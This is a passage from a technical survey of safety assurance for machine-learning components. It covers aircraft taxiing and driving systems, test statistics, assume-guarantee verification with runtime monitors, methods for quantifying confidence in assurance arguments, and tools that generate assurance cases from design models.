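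This could matter in the stop-sign example, where the table of conditions sets only a minimum score of 0.90. A detector that scores 0.99 on a clear day and 0.91 in frost would pass, even though frost has plainly affected it and slightly thicker frost might take it below the minimum. Somebody still has to decide how large a drop is reasonable. AMLAS has the same limitation throughout, because it lists the claims that need evidence but leaves the developer and the assessor to decide how much is enough.

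### What a clean test record can support

For the target of one excursion per million operations, statistics do settle how much is enough: about three million operations without an excursion. The calculation assumes that every operation has the same probability p of an excursion, independently of the others. The probability of n operations in a row without an excursion is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The developer needs an n for which a clean record would be unlikely if p were 10<sup>−6</sup> or higher:

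(1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>) ≈ 2,995,731

Here, 95% confidence means that an aircraft that fails to meet the target would have less than a 5% chance of completing this many operations without an excursion. The probability that the aircraft meets the target need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the assessor believed before the test.

As a rule of thumb, the number of operations needed without an excursion is three divided by the target rate. A single excursion during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 million operations. Even with no excursions, a hundred aircraft each taxiing ten times a day would need more than eight years to finish the test. If the developer retrained the network in the meantime, the count would probably have to start again.

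Simulation could produce three million runs much sooner, but it is hard to justify treating them as independent and representative. Runs that share a runway texture, a camera model and a set of weather scripts also share any mistakes in them. If the simulator draws every strip of sealant darker than the paint, none of the three million runs will test a strip that looks like paint. Hawkins and colleagues point out that friction and sensor noise are very difficult to simulate. AMLAS therefore requires a separate claim that the simulation is a good enough substitute for the real system. Without support for that claim, the 95% applies only to the simulated runway.

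Changing conditions cause a different problem, because the excursion rate depends on the mix of conditions. In an invented example, the rate is 0.1 per million in good conditions and 5 per million on wet evenings. If wet evenings account for 5% of operations, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 5, or about 0.35 per million, which meets the target. At an airport where they account for 30%, the overall rate is 1.57 per million, and the same aircraft misses the target.

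In reliability engineering, an operational profile describes how often each operating condition occurs. Cox, Banks and colleagues (2021) combine such a profile with evidence of robustness to argue for the reliability of learned components. The profile also needs supporting evidence, and the developer has to revise it when the weather, the route or the runway surface changes.

The AMLAS verification data cannot be used directly in the zero-failure formula either, because the team deliberately chose difficult images. These images help find weaknesses, but they do not give the failure rate in service. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* argues that a test set covering all real situations well enough to measure a miss rate would be too large to collect, so testers should concentrate on covering the critical inputs.

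### Proofs with and without the network

Formal verification of a network often means proving local robustness, which means that no change to one image below a set limit alters the network's answer. Hawkins and colleagues doubt the practical value of many such results. For example, if a network gives the same answer whenever the pixel values of one image change by less than 0.06, an engineer knows very little about how it will behave in rain.

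Paterson and colleagues suggest a more useful version, in which the tool DeepCert applies a mathematical model of fog to the images. In their illustrative plot, the stop-sign detector falls below its required score once the fog parameter exceeds 0.5. The developer must then show that fog in the operational design domain never gets that thick. Even then, the result covers only the images in the verification set. Paterson and colleagues also report that proofs of local robustness do not yet scale to the network sizes many industrial applications use.

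Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, leave the network out of the proof. They work out what its outputs would have to be like for the rest of the aircraft to be safe. Their method, a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, divides the system into two parts. M<sub>1</sub> consists of the controller and the aircraft's motion, and M<sub>2</sub> consists of the camera and the network. If P is the safety property and A is an assumption about M<sub>2</sub>, the argument runs:

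1. M<sub>1</sub> satisfies P in any system where A holds.
2. M<sub>2</sub> satisfies A.
3. Therefore M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> together satisfy P.

A program calculates the weakest A that makes the first line true. "Weakest" means that A rules out only the dangerous outputs, so the whole system is safe exactly when M<sub>2</sub> satisfies A. This gives a precise meaning to "the errors the controller can tolerate" in the network premise.

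To calculate A, the program starts from a model of M<sub>1</sub> as a finite set of states with labelled steps between them, and marks the states that violate P as errors. It then works backwards, also marking any state from which a step that the network cannot prevent leads to an error. After the program removes the errors, the remaining sequences of outputs are the safe ones.

Păsăreanu and colleagues study aircraft taxiing with TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates cross-track error and heading error. Their industrial partner supplied two safety properties, which required the aircraft to stay within 8 m of the centreline and to keep its heading within 35 degrees of it. The 8 m limit marks the edge of the taxiway, so the study addresses whether the aircraft leaves the taxiway, not the stricter 2 m claim.

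In the coarsest model, the aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right, with boundaries 2.7 m either side of the line. It points left, straight ahead or right, with boundaries at about 12 degrees. The controller can steer left, go straight or steer right. The model never reaches an error if the estimates are always correct, but it can reach one if they can be arbitrarily wrong.

Suppose the aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, and a wrong estimate makes the controller steer right. The aircraft is now on the right and pointing right. The next command must be to steer left, because either of the others would take the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. Three of the nine possible estimates produce that command:

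- on the right and pointing right, which is correct
- on the right and pointing straight ahead
- in the centre and pointing right.

The network can therefore make two kinds of mistake in this state without causing harm. A tester can check any labelled image against this looser requirement. The program produces similar requirements for other states. If the camera and network met all the requirements, A would hold and the modelled aircraft would be safe. According to Păsăreanu and colleagues, the industrial partner is using them to help decide what to demand of the network.

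The published error rates for a version of TaxiNet, measured on 11,108 images, suggest how far a real network can fall short. When the aircraft was on the left, the network placed it in the centre 68% of the time. For an aircraft on the right and pointing right, multiplying the published rates for position and heading gives a fully correct estimate 31% of the time and a safe one 74% of the time. About a quarter of the estimates would therefore break the requirement when the aircraft has no remaining margin. An overall accuracy figure could hide this if most test images came from near the centreline.

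### Guards that restrict the component

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the camera and network satisfy A, so they use a runtime monitor to check a version of A that refers only to the network's estimates. The monitor aborts the operation as soon as the sequence of estimates violates this assumption. It is small, with 7 states in the coarsest model and 301 when the position has 101 possible values. The larger one took 82 seconds to generate on a laptop.

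A check in the probabilistic tool PRISM confirmed that the modelled aircraft never violates either safety property when the monitor is in place. However, the probability that the monitor aborts the operation approaches 1 as the operation gets longer. This probability rises much more slowly with the more accurate of the study's two networks, so a better network still means fewer interruptions. An aircraft stopped on a runway is also a hazard, so the assurance case needs a separate claim about it.

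The guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft's motion. The monitor receives the network's estimates but not the true position. From a known start, it can still calculate where the modelled aircraft is, because in the model each estimate leads to one command and each command to one new position. On a wet runway, the nose wheel might skid and turn the real aircraft less than the model predicts, so the monitor would track the wrong position. A second sensor that measured the true position could correct this. The model also stops at an abort, whereas a real aircraft at 25 knots travels almost 13 m in the first second afterwards, before its brakes have had much effect.

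AMLAS requires one claim that any such guard detects the dangerous errors and another that the response to them is acceptable. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car measures the light level and hands control to the driver when it gets too dark for the pedestrian detector. Even if the light sensor works perfectly, the response fails if the driver is not ready to take over.

In another of their examples, the detector is right in 80% of frames and the car uses the majority result from a series of frames. If the errors in five frames were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But errors in consecutive frames are far from independent, because a pedestrian behind a van in one frame is usually still behind it in the next.

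A good guard can greatly reduce the testing needed. The network can cause an excursion only if it makes a dangerous error and the guard misses it. If the network makes such an error in fewer than one in 10,000 operations, and the guard misses fewer than one in 100 of these errors, then the network causes an excursion in fewer than one in a million operations.

To be 95% confident of both figures together, the developer can establish each with 97.5% confidence. That takes about 37,000 operations without a dangerous error, and 368 dangerous errors, all caught by the guard. This is much more practical than three million operations. Because the 37,000 operations contain no dangerous errors, engineers have to provoke the 368 separately, probably in simulation, and then argue that they resemble the errors the network will make in service.

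### Driving models that take instructions

AMLAS and assumption generation both need a boundary between the learned component and the rest of the system. Some newer driving systems hardly have one, such as those built on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and ordinary-language instructions and produces driving actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents part of a safety case for one such system, SimLingo, running in the CARLA driving simulator.

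Yu and colleagues are mainly concerned with the instructions given to the car. For example, a passenger might tell it to reverse without noticing a child behind it. The car industry's usual hazard analysis covers what can go wrong in each situation and how severe, likely and controllable it would be. To this they add "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a reasonable instruction. They consider nine situations, including junctions, lane changes, overtaking and reversing.

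The analysis leads to two patterns. Reject Instruction is for arguing that the system refuses dangerous instructions in each situation, and Accept Adequate Instructions is for arguing that it carries out safe ones. A case needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy Reject Instruction.

The patterns are a reasonable start, but the case built from them supports only a limited conclusion. Its top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, and the context restricts this claim to the simulator. Listing nine situations also gives no reason to think the list is complete. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work.

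Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional learned components, not generative models. Yu and colleagues do not work through the AMLAS stages for SimLingo, but several stages would be hard to complete. In stage 1, engineers give the component its own safety requirements. If one model handles both perception and driving decisions, it may have no separate stop-sign detector to which they can assign the 95% requirement. Engineers can set requirements for the model's driving as a whole, but these are almost the same as the requirements for the car.

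Stage 2 requires a list of the ways inputs can vary. Engineers can divide rain into four levels, but they cannot list every way of asking a car to overtake. The labels in stage 3 are also harder to agree on, because people have to label each instruction together with the scene. "Stop" is a safe instruction at a junction but a dangerous one in the fast lane of a motorway.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes further difficulties with generative models in general. Developers train these models on huge, uncurated data sets and discover many of their capabilities only afterwards. A carmaker that builds on such a model may be unable to show that the original training data met any safety-related requirement. Lee and colleagues also warn that a supplier may update a model when the system owner has no control over the change.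 This matters most if the car relies on a remote model, and much less if the model's weights are fixed and stored on board.

Assumption generation has the same difficulty with boundaries, because a VLA model may not output an estimate of the car's position that a monitor could check. Engineers could move the boundary outwards by treating the whole model as the unverified part. They would then calculate which driving actions are safe in each state and add a guard that blocks all others, a technique called shielding. But the guard would need the positions of nearby obstacles. SimLingo's only sensor is a camera, so the engineers would have to add another kind of sensor or a second vision network, and the second network would need its own safety argument.

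## Stating how much confidence a claim deserves

The 2 m argument is deductive, so the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline if all three premises are true. No assessor can be certain of all three, because test images only partly support the premise about the network. The assessor needs a way to state how strongly the evidence supports each premise and to work out how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

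Most numerical methods treat confidence as a subjective probability, which is an assessor's estimate of how likely a claim is to be true. For example, an assessor might be 95% sure that the aircraft will have fewer than one excursion per million operations. Only the 95% expresses confidence. The excursion rate describes the aircraft, as does any probability that engineers calculate from a model of its motion.

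The two kinds of probability affect each other. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for the overall risk R:

R = P<sub>ok</sub> × R<sub>ok</sub> + (1 − P<sub>ok</sub>) × R<sub>¬ok</sub>

P<sub>ok</sub> is the confidence that the argument is correct, R<sub>ok</sub> is the risk if the argument is correct, and R<sub>¬ok</sub> is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the aircraft has one excursion per million operations if the argument is correct and one per thousand if it is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the expected rate is about 51 per million, nearly all of it from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. With 99.9% confidence, the expected rate is still about two per million.

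### How doubt adds up

Suppose the assessor is 95% confident in each of the three premises. The conclusion is true whenever all of them are, so confidence in it should be at least the probability that all three are true. If the premises are independent, that probability is 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 86%.

If nobody knows how the premises depend on each other, the worst case is that the three 5% doubts never overlap. The probability that some premise is false is then 15%, which leaves 85%. For premises with confidences c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> and so on, the two calculations are:

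- independent premises: confidence ≥ c<sub>1</sub> × c<sub>2</sub> × … × c<sub>n</sub>
- any premises: confidence ≥ 1 − [(1 − c<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − c<sub>2</sub>) + … + (1 − c<sub>n</sub>)], or 0 if this is negative

The second formula is a Fréchet bound, and Bloomfield and Rushby call the calculation the sum of doubts. With three premises, the two results are almost the same, but the difference increases as more premises are added.

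| Premises, all needed | Confidence in each | If independent, at least | Whatever the dependence, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 85% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |
| 110 | 95% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 110 | 99% | 33% | 0% |
| 110 | 99.9% | 90% | 89% |

The last three rows match the size of real cases. Diemert's (2026) University of Victoria dissertation, *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, lists six published arguments that average 110 items of evidence each. If a top claim needed all 110 items, each would have to deserve about 99.95% confidence for the top claim to reach 95%. Probably no one can tell by judgement whether a test report deserves 95% or 99.95% confidence.

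A result of 0.4% is a lower limit, so it does not mean that the system is almost certainly unsafe. An aircraft can stay near the line even if a premise in its safety case is false. Real cases also contain items that back each other up, so the top claim may still hold if one of them fails.

### Choosing a rule for each step

Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations but now reserve them for particular kinds of step, because the resulting confidence in the top claim is always low and depends little on the argument's structure. In their new method, the choice of rule depends on how the sub-claims are related. The table shows the rules applied to their example of three sub-claims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

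| Relation between the sub-claims | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Add the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply the confidences, each given the earlier sub-claims (0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk | Average, weighted by share (here 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2) | 0.87 |
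| Each removes doubts that a stronger one also removes | Take the highest | 0.90 |
| Independent routes to the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three inputs give anything from 0.55 to 0.997, so the choice of rule can matter more than the evidence.

The last rule suits a claim that two different methods have checked. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. The assessor then multiplies this by the confidence in the side claim that the two methods are independent and different enough. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%.

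This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which makes little sense. If the two methods share a weakness, the test results are still some evidence, but the multiplication gives them no weight in that case.

The weighted average is correct when exactly one of several situations will occur, such as a single taxi operation on either a dry or a wet runway, but it is wrong for a claim that every hazard is under control. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that each of 19 hazards is under control and 10% confident about the twentieth. The equally weighted average is about 95%, but the probability that all 20 are under control is at most 10%.

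### Bayesian networks

Sub-claims often depend on each other in ways that the argument does not record. A Bayesian network can represent these dependencies as a diagram in which arrows mark direct influences between uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that influence it. When someone enters an observation, software uses Bayes' theorem to recalculate all the other probabilities.

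Bloomfield and Rushby use a Bayesian belief network to study confidence that a program is correct after it has passed its tests. The specification influences both the program and the test oracle, which decides whether a test output is right. A mistake in the specification can therefore produce a faulty program and an oracle that accepts its wrong outputs. An argument that puts the specification and the tests on separate branches would miss this possibility because it treats them as independent.

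In one model, which uses invented probabilities, a correct program has a 98.5% chance of passing its tests and an incorrect one has a 33% chance. The model's inputs also imply a 98.5% probability that the program is correct before any test. A pass raises that probability to 99.5%, so the tests add only one percentage point.

The ratio of the two pass rates, about three to one, better indicates what the tests contributed. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the logarithm of such a ratio to judge whether evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. When they require a specification that is easy to test against, the incorrect program's pass rate falls from 33% to 13%.

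People must draw the network and fill in its tables. A program cannot derive the network from the argument, because the argument does not contain the dependencies. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise building a network only for steps with complicated dependencies.

### Separating ignorance from disbelief

A confidence of 50% could mean that the evidence is evenly split or that there is no evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory separates the two by letting an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. The assessor divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possible answers. For a true-or-false claim, these sets are "true", "false" and "true or false". If m(B) is the mass on a set B, then for any set of answers A:

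- belief: Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every B contained in A
- plausibility: Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

If a reviewer assigns 0.7 to a claim being true and 0.1 to it being false, and leaves 0.2 uncommitted between the two, the claim has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 0.9.

Dempster's rule combines the masses from two independent sources by multiplying them pair by pair. It gives each product to the answers that both sets in the pair allow, discards the contradictory pairs and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If a second reviewer assigns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the combined masses are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05.

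The rescaling can produce badly wrong results when sources disagree. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that a strip of sealant caused an excursion and gives 1% to a gust of wind. Another is 99% sure that glare caused it and also gives 1% to wind. Wind is the only cause that both consider possible, so the rule gives it 100%. Researchers have proposed many replacement rules, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude from the number of proposals that nobody has found a satisfactory solution.

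Subjective logic uses a similar three-way split and can calculate it from counts. An opinion about a claim has four parts: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and base rate a. The first three add up to 1. The base rate is the probability to assume when there is no evidence, often 0.5. With r favourable observations, s unfavourable ones and a prior weight W, usually 2 for a true-or-false claim:

b = r / (r + s + W)

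d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

The probability that the opinion implies is b + a × u.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a network that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With a denominator of 2,442, the opinion is b = 0.956, d = 0.043 and u = 0.001.

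An uncertainty of 0.001 greatly overstates what a test set can show, because u in the formula depends only on the number of observations. It would be just as low if every image came from the same sunny afternoon, or if many of the labels were wrong. Copying each image ten times would reduce it to about 0.0001 without adding any information. Herd and colleagues therefore add uncertainty by hand to allow for how little they may know about the quality of the data. They then revise the resulting opinion with data from operation.

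The opinion depends heavily on how much uncertainty is added. If an assessor moved a fifth of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty, the opinion would become roughly 0.765 belief, 0.035 disbelief and 0.201 uncertainty. The formula gives that much uncertainty after only eight observations. One judgement about data quality would outweigh more than 2,400 test results, and subjective logic provides no way to determine what that judgement should be.

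Assessors can also easily attach the opinion to the wrong claim. The counts provide an estimate of the chance that the network will detect the next cone, if that cone resembles those in the test. A safety case, however, usually claims that the detection rate meets a requirement. If the images were representative and independent, these counts would make it almost certain that the rate is above 90% and below 99%, so a belief of 0.956 would be wrong for either claim. Herd and colleagues attach the opinion to a general claim about the network's performance, which hides the difference between the chance of detecting a cone and the confidence that the detection rate meets a requirement.

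### Counting the doubts removed

In Baconian assessment, named after the philosopher Francis Bacon, reviewers list the reasons to doubt a claim and count how many they have eliminated, instead of assigning a probability. If they have eliminated eight out of ten, they write 8|10. This records their progress and does not mean 80% confidence, because the two remaining doubts might be trivial or fatal.

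Diemert's list includes an argument for CERN's Large Hadron Collider that contains 105 defeaters. Nine are residual, meaning that no counter-argument resolves them. If the other 96 have been resolved, the score is 96|105. This is more useful than a percentage because a reader can look up the nine that remain.

However, the count can look worse when the review improves. If a reviewer thinks of a new doubt, such as the strip of sealant, 8|10 becomes 8|11 even though the aircraft is the same. A team could also improve its count by listing silly doubts and dismissing them.

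### Altered examples and the defenders' replies

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve published methods. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, they reproduced each method's own example and then altered it, keeping the original choices of weights and rules. For nine of the methods, they found a version of the example that gave an implausible result. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could replicate, and one had an example that did not suit this kind of test.

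With one Dempster–Shafer method, whether an argument is accepted can depend on how analysts divide up the hazards. The method gave an argument over 21 hazards a sufficiency score of 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway changed the evidence for one hazard from good to very bad, with a sufficiency of 0.05, the overall score fell only to 0.765, still high enough to accept the argument. They then merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.079, low enough to reject the argument.

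In a method based on Bayesian networks, cutting the confidence that the hazard list was complete from 85% to 0.1% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Another method, which used a questionnaire to rate hazard logs, could give the highest rating to a log that one incompetent engineer had written and another had checked, because its questions were about whether there was information on the engineers' competence, not whether they were competent.

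The published evidence for the methods was thin. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed short arguments, and the method's results differed from their answers by about as much as the students' own answers differed between two attempts. In a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 agreed that another method would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence. Neither study shows that systems with high scores are more likely to be safe.

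Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would not make these mistakes, because they calculate confidence only after people have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters. A claim with very bad evidence would fail before that calculation. For the hazard list, they multiply by the confidence that it is complete. Their method gives 76.5% in the original example. If confidence in the list's completeness were only 0.1%, the result would be close to zero, as it should be.

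They call the objection about dividing hazards contrived. In their version, one sub-claim has 95% confidence and another has 50%, for an average of 72.5%. Splitting the stronger one into ten parts, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They answer that each part would deserve less confidence than the whole. A simpler answer is to have the ten parts share the original weight of one half, which keeps the average at 72.5%.

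These replies deal with most of the altered examples, but they depend heavily on the earlier judgement of soundness. An assessor might accept each of 20 premises as true at 95% confidence, although the chance that all 20 are true could be 36% or less. If the assessor then averages the confidence values, the result is 95%, which doesn't reflect that lower chance.

Graydon and Holloway's main demand also remains unmet. They want to know whether different people applying a method to the same argument get similar results, whether different acceptable arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby offer worked examples, which cannot settle any of these questions.

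### Words with a formal meaning

Diemert's dissertation replaces percentages with words to avoid false precision. His language, Certus, has nine standard levels of belief, from "reject" through "uncertain" to "certain". Each word stands for a fuzzy set, which values can belong to partially, so neighbouring levels may overlap. Certus also has a denotational semantics, a set of rules that give every expression a mathematical value built from the values of its parts. Two tools that follow these rules should calculate the same belief from the same case.

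For the earlier GSN fragment, an author might write:

```
G3 is cases
  D1 >= high -> opposed,
  otherwise min(Sn2, high)
```

G3 is the claim that hidden markings do not carry the aircraft beyond 2 m, Sn2 is the test report on perception failover, and D1 is an added defeater, perhaps that the tests left out glare. If belief in the defeater is at least "high", the author is opposed to the claim. Otherwise, belief in the claim matches belief in the report, up to a maximum of "high". A reviewer can read and object to this rule more easily than a table of conditional probabilities. Certus also has ready-made rules, called macros, for taking the lowest, highest or average level.

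In one of several tests of the language, Diemert checked its stability by giving all the evidence the same belief in arguments up to five levels deep or five branches wide. The macros always returned that belief for the top claim. In the Bayesian method he used for comparison, evidence at 0.9 could produce a figure of 0.59 for the top claim.

When five premises each have "very high" confidence, Certus keeps the top level at "very high" too. Diemert counts this as an advantage, but it follows from how the macros work, since they take the lowest of the five equal values. It may even be a weakness, because Certus does not accumulate the doubt in each premise. If five independent premises each have a probability of 0.9 and the claim needs all of them, the probability that all five hold is only about 0.59.

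He tested sensitivity by varying the beliefs in single argument steps, and all nine macros responded as intended. For example, stronger belief in a defeater lowered belief in the claim it attacked, once the defeater was credible enough to matter. He did not test sensitivity over several steps, where a macro that takes the lowest level may be unaffected by most changes. The averaging macro can also hide a weak claim, much as the averages did in Graydon and Holloway's examples.

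For scalability, Diemert estimated the decisions a user would have to make for an idealised argument with 357 claims and items of evidence.

| Method | Every step needs its own detailed settings | One step in five does |
|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 416 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 |

The second column is more realistic, because about 21% of the steps in Diemert's trials needed a custom rule. But he calculated these figures without watching people use the methods, and he gave easy and hard decisions the same weight. He also applied Certus to the case for a prototype medical device, which shows that it can handle a real argument. It would take a trial with users to find out whether two assessors would choose the same words for the same evidence.

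### Judging confidence without a score

An assessor can also examine the doubts directly, without the calculation. In Assurance 2.0, every defeater must either be defeated or remain as a residual doubt that poses negligible risk. Bloomfield and Rushby sort residual doubts by risk, which combines the likelihood that the assessor was wrong to accept the doubt with its worst possible consequences. A doubt whose risk is above an agreed threshold is significant and must go back to the engineers. Minor doubts are acceptable individually but not in large numbers. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code checker might be tolerable, but a hundred might not be.

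NCC Group (2024), a security and assurance company, gives a template for a written judgement in which the evaluator states whether the system is adequately safe, based on the assurance case and other relevant documents. In this scheme, the evaluator uses numbers to explore trade-offs, not to determine the verdict.

Confidence stated in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that, before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials read the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. Graydon and Holloway argue that if nobody knows how well either qualitative review or the numerical approach works, the numerical one is riskier because it looks more precise. They do not claim that qualitative review is accurate.

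For now, calculated confidence seems most useful for finding weak points. An assessor of the taxiing aircraft could add up the doubts, see which premises contribute most, and focus the next month of testing on those. Approving the aircraft because the calculated confidence came to 95% would require evidence that such figures predict safety, and nobody has produced it.

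## Generating the case from design models

An assessor can weigh only the premises that somebody has written into the case. Engineers keep adding components and discovering hazards, and every change requires new goals, new links and another search for the right test report. Much of this work is copying, which a program can do if the engineers keep a design model, a machine-readable description of the system's components, connections, functions and hazards.

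### Filling in a pattern

The program also needs an assurance pattern. In GSN, each blank in a pattern is a phrase in curly brackets. As *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* explains, a small triangle under a box means that somebody still has to fill its blanks. The same box can also carry the hollow diamond for missing support. The usual procedure has seven steps:

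1. Obtain a design model.
2. Choose a pattern that suits the claim.
3. Map each blank to a query on the model, such as "every cause of this hazard".
4. Run the queries and copy the answers into the blanks, which engineers call instantiating the pattern.
5. Attach the evidence that the model links to each goal.
6. List the blanks and goals for which the queries found nothing.
7. Run the queries again after every change to the design.

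People do the first three steps, and the program can do most of the rest. *Safety Case Patterns* (Denney and Pai, 2015) gives a general way to specify the data a pattern needs and an algorithm for instantiating the pattern. Denney and Pai built both into AdvoCATE, a NASA tool for assurance cases.

For the taxiing aircraft, an illustrative pattern might be:

```
For every {cause} of a centreline violation:
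  Goal:     {cause} does not carry the aircraft beyond 2 m,
            because {barrier} prevents it
  Solution: {report} of a passed test
            on the current version of {barrier}
```

The design model would contain a table of causes, the components that act as barriers against them, and the evidence for each barrier. The last row lists the failure missing from the hand-drawn GSN fragment.

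| Cause | Component that acts as the barrier | Passed test |
|---|---|---|
| Controller malfunction | Controller failover | Report T1 |
| Hidden centreline markings | Perception failover | Report T2 |
| Sealant strip that looks like the centreline | Runtime monitor | None |

From these rows, the program generates three goals:

| Goal | Text | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G2 | Controller malfunction does not carry the aircraft beyond 2 m, because controller failover prevents it | T1 |
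| G3 | Hidden centreline markings do not carry the aircraft beyond 2 m, because perception failover prevents it | T2 |
| G4 | A sealant strip that looks like the centreline does not carry the aircraft beyond 2 m, because the runtime monitor prevents it | Open |

G4 gets a hollow diamond because the model has no test report for the runtime monitor. The program cannot determine whether nobody has run the test or somebody forgot to link the report, so an engineer has to check.

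Whether outdated evidence stays in the case depends on how the queries are worded. If the engineers install a new version of perception failover, the query for a test of the current version will find nothing, and G3 will become open too. A query for any report on perception failover would still attach T2, which describes software no longer on the aircraft.

The mapping in step 3 can also work on types instead of individual items. In one approach that Wei and colleagues describe, a weaving model links a type of blank in the pattern to a type of item in the design model, so when an engineer adds a fourth cause, it gets a goal without anybody adding a link. They object that this approach copies information into the case without linking the case back to the engineering files, so a tool cannot use those files to check the finished case.

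### Resolute: the argument as a proof

*Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) uses logical rules instead of a diagram with blanks. Gacek and colleagues developed their tool, also called Resolute, in a DARPA programme on the cyber-security of unmanned aircraft. The design model is in AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, which describes a system's processors, memories, programs and connections. Their model records what each component is connected to but not how it works inside.

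A claim in Resolute is a predicate, a statement about an item in the model. For example, `memory_protected(p)` means that other processes cannot alter the memory of process p. The user writes rules that give sufficient grounds for the claim. Under one rule, the claim holds if p runs on seL4, a secure operating-system kernel. Under another, it holds if every process that shares p's physical memory is known to be memory-safe. The second rule creates a sub-claim for each of those processes, so a few rules can produce a large case.

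The rules do not have to cover every way a claim could be true, so Resolute, unlike s(CASP), never treats a failed proof as evidence for the opposite claim. To argue that something has violated p's memory, a user must write a separate claim with its own rules for detecting a violation. Calculations, such as adding up message delays or running an outside analysis tool, sit on a separate level below the claims. They have definite answers, so a rule can also use the fact that one came out false.

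To generate a case, the engineer adds a "prove" statement to a component in the model. Resolute then searches for a proof. If it finds one, it produces the assurance case by replacing each logical step with the English sentence that the user attached to that step's claim.

The main example is a small drone whose motor controller should receive messages only from the ground station. The argument has two parts: only the ground station can send messages that pass a component called Decrypt, and the motor controller receives only messages that have passed it. Two rules support the second part. If "clean" stands for "receives or carries only messages that have passed Decrypt", they are roughly:

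- A component is clean if every connection into it is clean or carries sensor data.
- A connection is clean if nothing can alter its data and its source is either Decrypt or a clean component.

Each rule refers to the other, so Resolute works back through the drone one connection at a time. The motor controller gets its commands from the navigation component. That component receives sensor data, which the first rule allows, and messages from the telemetry component, which gets them from Decrypt. Every branch ends at an acceptable source, so the proof succeeds.

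Gacek and colleagues then ran the same rules on a second model, in which a safety controller can send commands by radio without going through Decrypt. The proof failed at the radio component, and Resolute marked the claims above it as failed. Someone updating the case by hand could easily miss this change, because the new connection is far from the motor controller.

However, the proof depends on the engineers drawing every connection. As printed, the first rule holds for any component with no incoming connections, because there is nothing to check. If the second model had shown the radio's output but not the signal it receives, the proof would have succeeded even though the real drone still had the bypass. The rules also assume that every component on the path is trustworthy, so a telemetry component that received only decrypted messages but sent harmful ones of its own would pass.

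Gacek and colleagues had to change very few of the rules for the full flight software, which has 35 threads and seven times as many software components as the first model. The main difficulty was that data in the real drone flows in loops, which the two simple rules cannot handle. The replacement rules calculate the set of components that messages can reach before they pass through Decrypt. The rules then build an argument that this set is complete and that no component in it has access to the motor controller.

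Users can write any rules they like, so Gacek and colleagues leave expert reviewers to decide whether an argument is acceptable. The 2014 version also had no place to record context or assumptions. For the taxiing aircraft, users would have had to write the dusk and the wet runway into the claims themselves.

### Vanderbilt's generator and the remote-control car

In *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020), Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues take more of the argument's structure from the design. Their generator, from Vanderbilt University, uses diagrams of the system's functions and components together with a table of evidence. Each row of the table gives a claim about one component, the kind of evidence that supports it, and the assumptions under which the evidence holds. A person links the evidence to the components, writes the assumptions and decides when the evidence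 is enough to support a claim.

Starting from the top claim, the generator repeats three operations:

- **Seal** searches the table for evidence that directly supports a goal and closes the branch if it finds enough.
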